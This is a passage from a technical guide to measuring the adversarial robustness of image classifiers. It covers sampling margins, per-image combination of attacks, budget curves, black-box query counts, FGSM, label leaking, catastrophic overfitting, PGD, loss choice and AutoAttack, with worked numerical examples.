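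This calculation uses an approximation that works well for samples of this size. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out that accuracy is an unbiased estimate of a probability, so general results such as Hoeffding's inequality also apply to it. Hoeffding's inequality needs no approximation but gives a wider margin of 4.3 points for 1,000 images.

Evaluations commonly use 1,000 images. Dong and colleagues used all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 but only 1,000 from ImageNet, and *BlackboxBench* (2023) tests some of its attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. For a robust accuracy of 38%, the margin of error is about 1 percentage point with 10,000 images and nearly 10 with 100. A sample with one image per class gives almost no information about any particular class.

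Testing two models on the same images makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose an attack breaks 30 images only on model P and 10 only on model Q, and the other 960 give the same result on both. The difference in robust accuracy is 2 points, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so Q is probably better, even though the separate ranges for the two models overlap. To make this comparison, the tester has to keep the result for every image, not just the totals.

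The margin covers only the error from sampling images at random. It does not cover error from using a weak attack, and a stronger attack could reduce the robust accuracy in the example to far below 35%.

### Combining attacks image by image

Suppose the tester runs two other attacks on the same model. Attack A breaks 500 of the 950 images and attack B breaks 450, so robust accuracy is 45% measured with A alone and 50% with B alone. Both attacks break 310 of the same images, only A breaks another 190, and only B breaks another 140, for a total of 640. An attacker who can run both needs only one of them to work on a given image, so robust accuracy is (950 − 640)/1,000, or 31%.

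The two totals are not enough to work this out. If every image that B breaks were also one that A breaks, robust accuracy would be 45%, and if they had no image in common it would be 0%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each input by the attack that does worst damage to it. Write s(a, x) = 1 if the model still labels x correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise. The tester should report

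the average over x of [ the minimum over a of s(a, x) ],

and not the minimum over a of the average over x, which is the result of the best single attack.

Carlini and colleagues say that in practice the two figures are often very close. Croce and Hein's results mostly support this. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. On the 46 models in their main results table, the combined robust accuracy was at most 2.2 points below that of the best single attack, so the 14-point gap in the example is unusually large.

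The larger benefit of combining the four attacks was that nobody had to know in advance which would work best. On one CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 79.28%, the individual attacks left robust accuracies of 79.28%, 39.99%, 32.34% and 20.44%. The combination left 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% originally reported for the defence. The first attack, which failed completely on this model, was the best of the four on several others.

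### Success at different budgets

An ASR applies only to the budget ε at which it was measured, so the tester can plot robust accuracy or ASR against ε to see how the model performs at other budgets. If d(x) is the minimum distance from image x to an error, with d(x) = 0 for images that the model already gets wrong, then robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images for which d(x) is greater than ε. The robust accuracy curve starts at the clean accuracy and falls as the budget grows.

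A minimum-norm attack estimates d(x) directly, so one run on each image gives the whole curve. A fixed-budget attack has to run again at each budget, although a tester can save time by using binary search to find the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds on each image.

Here are two invented models, with budgets in grey levels out of 255. P is the model from the running example, which had a robust accuracy of 38% under an attack at 8/255.

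| Budget | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 95% | 85% | 70% | 38% | 12% | 2% |
| Model Q | 84% | 76% | 66% | 47% | 30% | 16% |

P is ahead by 4 points at 4/255, but Q is ahead by 9 points at 8/255. A developer could promote either model by choosing the budget that favours it. Both budgets are standard choices. Croce and Hein use 8/255 for most CIFAR-10 models and 4/255 for ImageNet.

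Rankings of real defences also change with the budget. Dong and colleagues found that the order of two defences could depend on the budget or the number of attack steps. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues examined models from *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark that ranks defences by robust accuracy at one budget. Varying an L2 budget on CIFAR-10 moved 17 defences by at least five places in the ranking, and varying an L∞ budget on ImageNet moved all ten models by at least two.

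Scionis and colleagues propose ranking defences by the gap between each one's curve and the best result any model achieves at each budget, summed over the whole range. This prevents a developer from choosing a convenient ε, but it also gives weight to budgets the threat model may exclude. If the threat model sets a limit of 4/255, a buyer should prefer P, regardless of the results at 12/255. When the right limit is uncertain, the curves are more informative than any ranking.

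An attack without a budget should eventually succeed on every image, if only by turning it into a genuine example of another class, so a success rate below 100% points to a fault in the attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median size of the change instead of the success rate. The median is the budget at which the attack succeeds on half of the images, about 6.5 grey levels for P and 7.4 for Q if the curves are straight between the points in the table. If the attack fails on a few images, the tester can still calculate the median, but can calculate the mean only by leaving those images out.

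The median does not measure how hard the more resistant half of the images is to break. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead report the change needed for 90% success, measured as the mean of the squared pixel changes. For one undefended model they trained to recognise vegetable seeds, this value fell from 1.74 millionths to 0.17 millionths as the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side.

Curves can also be used to grade attacks. Cinà and colleagues take the smallest change that any attack in their collection found for each image, and draw the curve that results. Let ε₀ be the budget at which this best curve reaches zero. The score of an attack is

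(clean accuracy × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area under the best curve).

With a clean accuracy of 0.9, an ε₀ of 10, and areas of 5 and 4, the score is (9 − 5)/(9 − 4) = 0.8. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 1, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, and none scored 1 on average across the models. They allowed each attack the same number of passes through the network, forward or backward, because a step of one attack can take several times as much computation as a step of another. The best curve includes only results that these attacks found, so a score of 1 would not show that an attack had found the smallest possible changes.

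### Queries and transfer in black-box attacks

An attacker who has to query the model may face a charge for each query, a limit on their number, or the risk that someone notices. Black-box tests therefore report the number of queries together with the success rate. Suya and colleagues compared three attacks that could see the target model's confidence in every class, and gave the attacker four substitute models to work with:

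| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, a random search that ignores the substitutes | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF, which uses the substitutes to choose search directions | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square, which tries examples made on the substitutes, then runs Square Attack where they fail | 100% | 117 |

Square Attack and Hybrid-Square have equal success rates, but Hybrid-Square needs about a twentieth of the queries. Researchers had presented ODS-RGF as an improvement on Square Attack, but a simple combination of existing methods easily beat it when given the same knowledge.

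An average number of queries is hard to interpret unless the tester states how failures count toward it. Suppose an attack may send up to 10,000 queries per image. It succeeds on 90 of 100 images with 100 queries each, and fails on the other 10 after sending all 10,000. The average is 100 queries over the successes and 1,090 over all images. Averaging over successes alone gives an attack a lower figure if it fails on hard images than if it succeeds on them with many queries. Plotting the success rate against the number of queries avoids this problem.

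The success rate also depends on what the model returns. Suya and colleagues report that within 10,000 queries, the best attack using only the predicted label succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks using the model's confidence in every class almost always succeeded.

If the attacker cannot query the target at all, he makes adversarial examples on a substitute model and hopes that they work on the target. The *transfer rate* is the share that do, and its denominator also needs stating. Suppose the target labels 950 images correctly, and the altered versions of 760 of them fool the substitute. The target misclassifies 285 of those 760, plus 19 that did not fool the substitute. Among the examples that fooled the substitute, the transfer rate is 285/760, or 37.5%, which measures how well successful examples carry over to the target. The ASR against the target, which measures the threat to it,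 is 304/950, or 32%.

Success on the substitute is a poor guide to when an attack should stop. In targeted tests, Suya and colleagues found that attacks reached 100% success on the substitutes almost immediately, while success on the target kept rising for much longer. One attack's success rate on the target rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when they let it run. Against a target hardened by adversarial training, however, another attack's success peaked after about ten steps, although its loss on the substitutes kept improving.

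Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after a fixed number of steps, which favours attacks whose steps are slow and elaborate. Suya and colleagues found that one attack had a slightly lower success rate than another after 100 steps, but a higher one when each had 30 minutes per batch of images, because it ran nearly twice as fast. They recommend running each attack until its success rate levels off and comparing attacks by running time, since an attacker is more likely to be limited by time than by the number of steps.

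## Running the fast gradient sign method

Suppose a white-box attacker may move each pixel value of an image by at most ε and wants the change δ that raises the loss most. Finding that change exactly is impractical for a neural network, so the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) solves an easier problem, in which the loss near the image is a straight-line function of the pixels:

L(w, x + δ, y) ≈ L(w, x, y) + s₁δ₁ + s₂δ₂ + … + sₙδₙ.

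Here n is the number of pixel values, and s₁ to sₙ are the slopes that make up the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The first term does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximise the sum. Each δᵢ appears in a single term and can take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others are. The best choice is ε where the slope is positive and −ε where it is negative, which gives

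x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(w, x, y)).

The symbol ∇ₓL stands for the gradient, and the sign function turns each of its components into 1, −1 or 0. The attack takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

FGSM uses the sign of the gradient because its budget is an L∞ one, which limits only the largest change to any pixel. Once one pixel has moved by ε, moving the others by ε uses no more of the budget, so a pixel with a gentle slope should move as far as one with a steep slope. In the four-pixel example, FGSM at ε = 0.1 lowers the score by 0.5, while changes proportional to the gradient, with the largest set to 0.1, lower it by only 0.375. Under an L2 budget, every pixel's movement uses some of the budget, so the proportional step is better. With an L2 budget of 0.2, it lowers the score by 0.55, compared with 0.5 for FGSM.

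To aim at a particular label t, the attacker lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for the true label:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(w, x, t)).

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) either choose the target label t at random or use the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

Finally, the attacker clips any value below 0 or above 1 back into the valid range, so a pixel that is already black cannot get darker. The clipped image still solves the simplified problem, because each pixel moves as far in its best direction as ε and the valid range allow. If ε is a whole number of grey levels, the result needs no rounding.

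### When one step is enough

For logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with the loss ln(1 + e^(−score)), FGSM finds the most damaging change within the budget. The score for the right answer is linear in the pixels, and the loss always grows as that score falls, so FGSM changes each pixel in the right direction. The straight-line formula slightly underestimates the rise in loss, predicting 0.23 in the four-pixel example when the actual rise is 0.26.

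In a deep network, the gradient changes as the pixels change. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out that FGSM is sure to find the worst perturbation if the gradient is the same throughout the allowed region. They measure how close a model is to this condition with *gradient alignment*, the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It is 1 if the two always point the same way and about 0 if they are at right angles. When alignment is low, the FGSM step may not fool the model. FGSM also changes almost every pixel by the full ε, so it cannot find an adversarial example that needs smaller changes.

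### Many small changes

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and explained why such small changes work. If a linear model has n inputs whose weights have an average size of m, FGSM shifts the score by εmn when it changes each input by ε. The shift therefore grows with n even if the change to each pixel stays the same.

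A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has n = 3,072 inputs. If each weight has size m = 0.01 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031, FGSM shifts the score by about 0.0003 per input, or 0.96 in total. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the changes cancel out and the typical shift is εm√n, or 0.017. FGSM's shift is √n times larger, here about 55 times, so random noise is a poor substitute for it.

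### The 2014 results

The best-known demonstration used GoogLeNet, an image classification network. A single FGSM step with ε = 0.007 changed its classification of a panda photograph to "gibbon". On GoogLeNet's input scale, 0.007 is one grey level, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record. A reader who assumed a scale from 0 to 1 would mistake it for nearly two grey levels.

Goodfellow and colleagues also used ε = 0.25 to attack several models trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. That is a large change to each pixel, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the altered digits.

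| Model | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, telling 3s from 7s | 99% | not given |
| Softmax classifier, a linear model with one score per digit | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, a deep network made of piecewise linear units | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks combined | 91.1% | not given |
| Shallow RBF network, which is confident only near stored examples | 55.4% | 1.2% |

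The logistic regression model had an error of 1.6% on the unaltered digits. Combining twelve networks did not help. The RBF network made many errors but had almost no confidence in them, so ignoring low-confidence answers would have removed most of the errors. But RBF networks perform poorly on ordinary variation in images.

The researchers then trained a larger maxout network on a loss that weighted the original images and their FGSM versions equally, regenerating the FGSM versions as the network changed. Error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and error on unaltered digits fell from 0.94% to an average of 0.78%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size had almost no effect on resistance to FGSM, leaving the error at 86% or 90% depending on the type of noise.

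They also tested whether adversarial examples made on one network worked on the other. Examples made on the original network gave the adversarially trained network an error of 19.6%, and examples made on the adversarially trained network gave the original an error of 40.9%. The 19.6% error should have raised suspicion, because attacking the adversarially trained network with full access to it produced a slightly lower error of 17.9%. FGSM was therefore missing adversarial examples within the budget, and the network was less robust than the 17.9% error suggested.

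### Is linearity the cause?

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that adversarial examples come from the linearity of deep networks, not from their extreme nonlinearity, as earlier researchers had suspected. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easy to train, and such networks inherit the weakness of linear models. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, since models trained for the same task learn similar weights and the same direction harms them all. In support, when the maxout network and the softmax classifier both misread an altered digit, they agreed on the wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks.

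Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score also grows with the number of inputs, so the shift need not grow relative to it. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side, which multiplied the number of inputs by about 50. Fooling a linear classifier on 99% of the digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel at either size. This is a fair reply to the dimension argument as originally stated, though enlarging a picture adds pixels without adding much information. By contrast, in the seed-recognition experiments described earlier, which used a deep network, the change needed per pixel fell as resolution rose.

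Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem without adversarial examples. The left half of each image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half, so its answer changes only if the right half is turned from black towards white, which would change a person's answer too. Linearity and thousands of inputs are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. They argue that adversarial examples arise because the boundary between two classes can lie very close to the data if it tilts in directions in which the training images hardly vary.

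Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed a way to find every point at which a network's slope changes along a line between two inputs. They found that several networks were less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions, so they rejected the linear explanation's core assumption that these networks are sufficiently linear.

More recent explanations rely on geometry or on how networks store information. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) took the images that a network confidently assigns to one class and estimated how many independent directions they vary in. For an undefended network, the estimate was about 3,060 of a possible 3,072, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of the class. If each class fills nearly the whole space, every image is close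 to every class. Across 18 networks, those with lower counts tended to be more robust. However, all the sampled images began as random noise, which already varies in every direction, so part of the high count may reflect the starting points.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples at least partly to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with one another. It also notes that no explanation is widely accepted. A tester can use FGSM without knowing the cause. The attack works if the gradient at the image still predicts reasonably well how the loss changes a distance ε away, and the tester can measure that for each model.

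### Why FGSM success is a poor measure of robustness

Kurakin and colleagues compared one-step and multi-step attacks on a large ImageNet model. Both attacks aimed at the least likely label. The one-step attack was the targeted form of FGSM, and the multi-step attack repeated it in steps of one grey level, staying within the same budget. The table gives the share of images that the model still labelled correctly, with budgets in grey levels:

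| Training and attack | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one step | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Ordinary training, many steps | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Trained on one-step attacks, one step | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Trained on one-step attacks, many steps | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

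In the first row, accuracy rises from 27.2% to 29.5% when the budget doubles from 8 to 16. This is a warning sign, because true robust accuracy can never rise with the budget. The one-step attack overshoots because it moves every pixel the full distance, even when a shorter move would have worked.

The last two rows matter more for judging a defence. Adversarial training appears effective against a one-step attack, with 73.9% accuracy at ε = 16, but accuracy is only 1.5% against a many-step attack, barely above the undefended model's 0.7%. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the apparent robustness of models trained this way comes mainly from gradient masking, in which the gradients stop being useful to the attack although adversarial examples still exist.

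### Label leaking

A model sometimes classifies FGSM images more accurately than unaltered ones. Kurakin and colleagues trained a model on FGSM images, and it correctly labelled 76.6% of unaltered images but 88.7% of images altered by FGSM at ε = 8. They called this effect *label leaking*. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, so the pattern it adds to an image can contain information about the label, and a model trained on many such patterns can learn to use that information.

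With the four-pixel classifier, FGSM makes the same change to every image whose true label is A and the opposite change to every image whose true label is B, so anyone who recognised the pattern could name the label from it alone. In a deep network, the patterns vary from image to image, but a single step still produces fairly predictable ones.

A label is leaked if the model classifies the altered image correctly when the attack used the true label, and incorrectly when the attack did not. By this definition, the adversarially trained MNIST network from 2014 leaked at most 79 labels out of 10,000, at ε = 0.3, which was too few to notice beside the errors the attack caused.

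Kurakin and colleagues advise against evaluating robustness with one-step methods that use the true label, and suggest using the model's predicted label instead. They found that label leaking, in which accuracy under attack exceeds clean accuracy, disappeared when the attack did not use the true label or took several steps. But *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack never received the true label, and argues that it is a natural result of training on one-step attacks. After such training, a full step along the gradient can lower the loss. Replacing the true label with the predicted one therefore does not reliably prevent label leaking. If it occurs, the tester should discard the result, since a real attacker could leave the images unchanged.

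### Catastrophic overfitting

A model can also learn to resist FGSM while losing all its resistance to stronger attacks. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this *catastrophic overfitting*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack, using 50 steps and 10 random starting points:

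| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

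In the versions with a random start, the attack first moves each pixel by a random amount within the allowed limit, then takes the gradient step, then clips the total change to 8/255. Accuracy on unperturbed inputs does not show which models have failed.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed a similar network through training and saw the same sudden collapse around the 23rd epoch (pass through the training data). Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone who tested only with FGSM would have concluded that the model had become twice as robust. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The loss had become so curved that the gradient at an image gave almost no information about the loss nearby, and the network was now training on attacks that had no effect.

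Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helped by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD attacks that they forced to move every pixel by the full budget, as FGSM does. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD, so variety did not explain the benefit. They argue that a random start helps by making the total change smaller, which keeps the straight-line approximation accurate. When they stopped training before any collapse, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.4%, about the same as the 45.6% for FGSM with a random start.

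A random start is only a partial remedy. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 experiments, it failed completely at a budget of 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that, at a budget where a random start had seemed to work, it only delayed the collapse from about the 20th epoch to the 70th. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, which adds a penalty for low gradient alignment, prevented the collapse in runs of up to 200 epochs but made training about three times slower than with plain FGSM.

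Researchers still disagree about what happens inside the network. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the model almost completely forgets features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the FGSM pattern to a backdoor trigger, because the network learns to respond to the pattern instead of the picture. These accounts may be compatible, since a network that responds to the pattern has less need for the picture's features.

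In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the network's weights every 100 batches of training images to examine the collapse more closely. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, whose accuracy under PGD stayed at 44–46% throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones removed about three quarters of the robustness but changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, so minimizing that loss would do little to move the weights back.

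Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD drops on held-out images. This does not work for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts too, so Pan combined it with a modified one-step method. Half of that method's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none of four runs did with them, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%.

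Developers can detect the collapse with little computation if they choose the attack carefully. Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on a single batch of training images after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy suddenly fell. But Pan found that PGD with three steps of 2/255 missed the collapse, with measured accuracy rising to 86%. Three such steps change a pixel by at most 6/255, so this attack could not use the full 8/255 budget.

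### What FGSM is still good for

FGSM is a useful first check because it takes seconds. If it makes a model misclassify 90% of the images it had labeled correctly, the tester can reject the model at that perturbation budget without trying a stronger attack. FGSM is also a baseline for multi-step attacks. A multi-step attack that does worse than FGSM on the same model probably has a bug or poor settings.

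FGSM's apparent advantage in early tests of attacks through a substitute model came almost entirely from how success was counted. Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial examples on one ImageNet model and tried them on another of the same design, at ε = 16. Of the FGSM examples that fooled the first model, 56% also fooled the second, compared with 46% for a multi-step version of FGSM. These rates left out examples that failed to fool the first model, and FGSM produced more of those. Over all the altered images, the second model's error was 52% for FGSM and 51% for the multi-step attack.

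FGSM's most valuable remaining use is in training robust models quickly. Wong and colleagues combined it with a random start and standard techniques for speeding up training, and trained a CIFAR-10 model to 45% accuracy under PGD in 6 minutes. For ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 2/255, they reached 43% in 12 hours, compared with about 50 hours for the best earlier method they knew of. They also showed that this robustness can be real. On a digit network small enough to check exhaustively by mathematical methods, FGSM training gave a proved robust accuracy of 96.8% at ε = 0.1, compared with 96.7% for PGD training.

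Later one-step methods have nearly closed the gap with PGD training on CIFAR-10. *SORA* (2026) groups their safeguards against collapse by strategy, such as adding random noise or adapting the step size. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained more than twenty methods on the same network and data and tested them with AutoAttack. Plain FGSM training reached 37.3% accuracy because the benchmark kept the version of each model that did best under PGD during training. The best one-step methods reached about 50%, compared with 50.5% for the best PGD training, in less than half the training time.

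A result in the same benchmark shows why the final test should be stronger than ten-step PGD. Over three runs, a one-step method called ELLE averaged 50.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce those AutoAttack figures. If that happened, one of the three models had almost no robustness, and ten-step PGD failed to reveal it.

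## Running multi-step and combined attacks

FGSM computes the gradient once and moves every pixel the full distance, although the gradient may change on the way. The *basic iterative method*, which Kurakin and colleagues proposed in 2016, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) adds a random starting point to this method. PGD is the most common white-box attack on image classifiers, and many of the stronger attacks are variations on it.

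### PGD step by step

Under an L∞ budget, PGD first moves each pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε, which gives x₀. It then repeats the step

xₖ₊₁ = P[ xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(w, xₖ, y)) ].

Here α is the step size and P is the *projection*, which sets any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. The range extends ε to either side of the pixel's original value, but not beyond black or white.

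Take a pixel with an original value of 128, a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, all in grey levels out of 255. The pixel may take any value from 120 to 136. Suppose that the random start puts it at 133:

| Step | Sign of the gradient | Value after the step | Value after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 135 | 135 |
| 2 | + | 137 | 136 |
| 3 | + | 138 | 136 |
| 4 | − | 134 | 134 |

FGSM would have changed this pixel from 128 to 136 in one step and left it there. PGD also reaches 136, but by step 4 the other pixels have changed too and the slope at this pixel has turned negative, so PGD can then lower the pixel from that limit. The basic iterative method follows the same rule but starts from the original value, so it would pass through 130, 132 and 134 before reaching 136.

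Under an L2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and the projection shrinks the total change if it exceeds the budget. For example, if the change has length 0.6 and the budget is 0.5, the projection multiplies every pixel's change by 0.5/0.6.

The loss can fall as well as rise during a run, so the attack should keep the best image it has found. Cinà and colleagues note that many implementations return only the last image. If the model mislabels the image after step 3 but labels it correctly from step 4 onward, these implementations record a failure.

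### Step size, number of steps and restarts

With a budget of 8, the permitted range is 16 levels wide. A step of 16 always moves the pixel to one end or the other, so the attack never tests a value in between. A step of 0.08 is too small, because a pixel that starts at 120 could reach at most 128 in 100 steps.

The number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength, because more steps do not make up for a poor step size. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD at seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, on four adversarially trained models. The loss levelled off after a few steps except at extremely small step sizes, which did no better in the end.

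Restarting an attack from new random points helps when success depends on the starting point. The tester counts a success if any run succeeds. If each run has an independent 20% chance of breaking a certain image, five runs have a 67% chance of breaking it at least once. But restarts won't help if the attack follows a useless gradient from every starting point.

### Why cross-entropy can fail

Before a classifier gives probabilities, it computes a raw score for each class, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

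pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K)),

where K is the number of classes. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p_y, where y is the true label. Its gradient with respect to the image is

∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + the sum of pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ over all i ≠ y.

If the model gives the right answer a probability p_y close to 1, every other pᵢ is close to 0, so all the terms nearly vanish. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny value is harmless if the computer stores it exactly but causes trouble if the computer rounds it to zero.

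Carlini and Wagner's *margin loss* avoids this by using the logits directly. In its untargeted form it is the highest wrong logit minus the true one:

CW = max(zᵢ over i ≠ y) − z_y.

It is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Croce and Hein's *difference-of-logits-ratio* (DLR) loss divides this margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

DLR = [max(zᵢ over i ≠ y) − z_y] / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

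Suppose a model gives logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is the true one. Multiplying all the logits by 10 or 100 changes none of the model's answers, so it cannot make the model more robust. The losses respond differently:

| Logits | 1 − p_y | CW loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.14 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 50, 30, 10, 0 | 0.000000002 | −20 | −0.5 |
| 500, 300, 100, 0 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | −200 | −0.5 |

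The number in the last row is too small for the 32-bit arithmetic that networks commonly use, so the computer stores it as zero. The cross-entropy gradient is then zero for every pixel, and PGD stays at its starting point. The CW gradient remains nonzero, but it scales with the logits, so a defence that made them extremely small could still cause problems. Rescaling the logits does not change the DLR loss. However, its formula needs at least three classes, so it does not work for a detector that only chooses between "malicious" and "harmless".

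Croce and Hein found this failure in a published CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Almost every component of its cross-entropy gradient was zero. An attack using the cross-entropy loss left a robust accuracy of 79.67%, while the same type of attack using the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn, left 41.16%. Dividing the logits by a constant before running ordinary PGD also revealed most of the weakness.

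Carlini and Wagner had already shown the advantage of logits in 2016, when they compared seven losses on MNIST. Their attack looks for the smallest successful change by minimising the size of the change plus a constant c times the loss. In one set of runs with randomly chosen target labels, a margin loss succeeded on 44% of images when computed from probabilities and on all of them when computed from logits. Cross-entropy also succeeded on every image, but it needed a larger average L2 change, 4.35 compared with 3.47 for the logit margin.

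They traced the problem to the choice of c. For one loss based on probabilities, the average gradient was about a millionth at the original image and about a half at the nearest adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the attack was therefore far too large later, when the attack needed to keep the change to the image small.

### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD, also by Croce and Hein, chooses its own step size, so the tester sets only the number of steps. It begins with a step of 2ε, or 16 levels at a budget of 8, to explore the permitted region widely. At fixed checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step. In a run of 100 steps, they come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step if either condition holds:

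- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss so far has not improved since then.

For example, if only 12 of the first 22 steps raise the loss, the step size drops from 16 levels to 8. After each halving, the attack returns to the best image it has found and searches more closely around it. It also uses *momentum*, adding a quarter of the previous move to three quarters of the new one.

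Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks. These are the average robust accuracies for Auto-PGD and for the PGD version that most often did best, which used momentum and a step of ε/4:

| Attack | Cross-entropy | CW loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing the cross-entropy loss lowered the measured accuracy by 4 to 6 points, while the automatic step size lowered it by 1 or 2. Changing the loss is therefore the better first step for a tester who has time to improve only one setting. CW and DLR gave similar averages, but DLR was less likely to greatly overestimate a model's robustness. On individual models, robust accuracy measured with CW was up to 21 points higher than with DLR, and at most 5 points lower.

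### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack's four attacks are two versions of Auto-PGD and two older attacks. Their settings are the same for every model:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps. This is close to the attack that most researchers already used.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels. It still works when cross-entropy gradients vanish.
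- FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It treats the model as linear near the current image, steps to the estimated boundary with another class, and keeps pulling the image back towards the original.
- Square Attack, a random search of up to 5,000 queries. It needs no gradients, so it may succeed when they are useless.

Results for five of the models that Croce and Hein tested show what each attack adds. All figures after the first column are robust accuracies:

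| Model and clean accuracy | Originally reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 89.69% | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 92.82% | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 93.79% | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
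| MNIST, 98.53% | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

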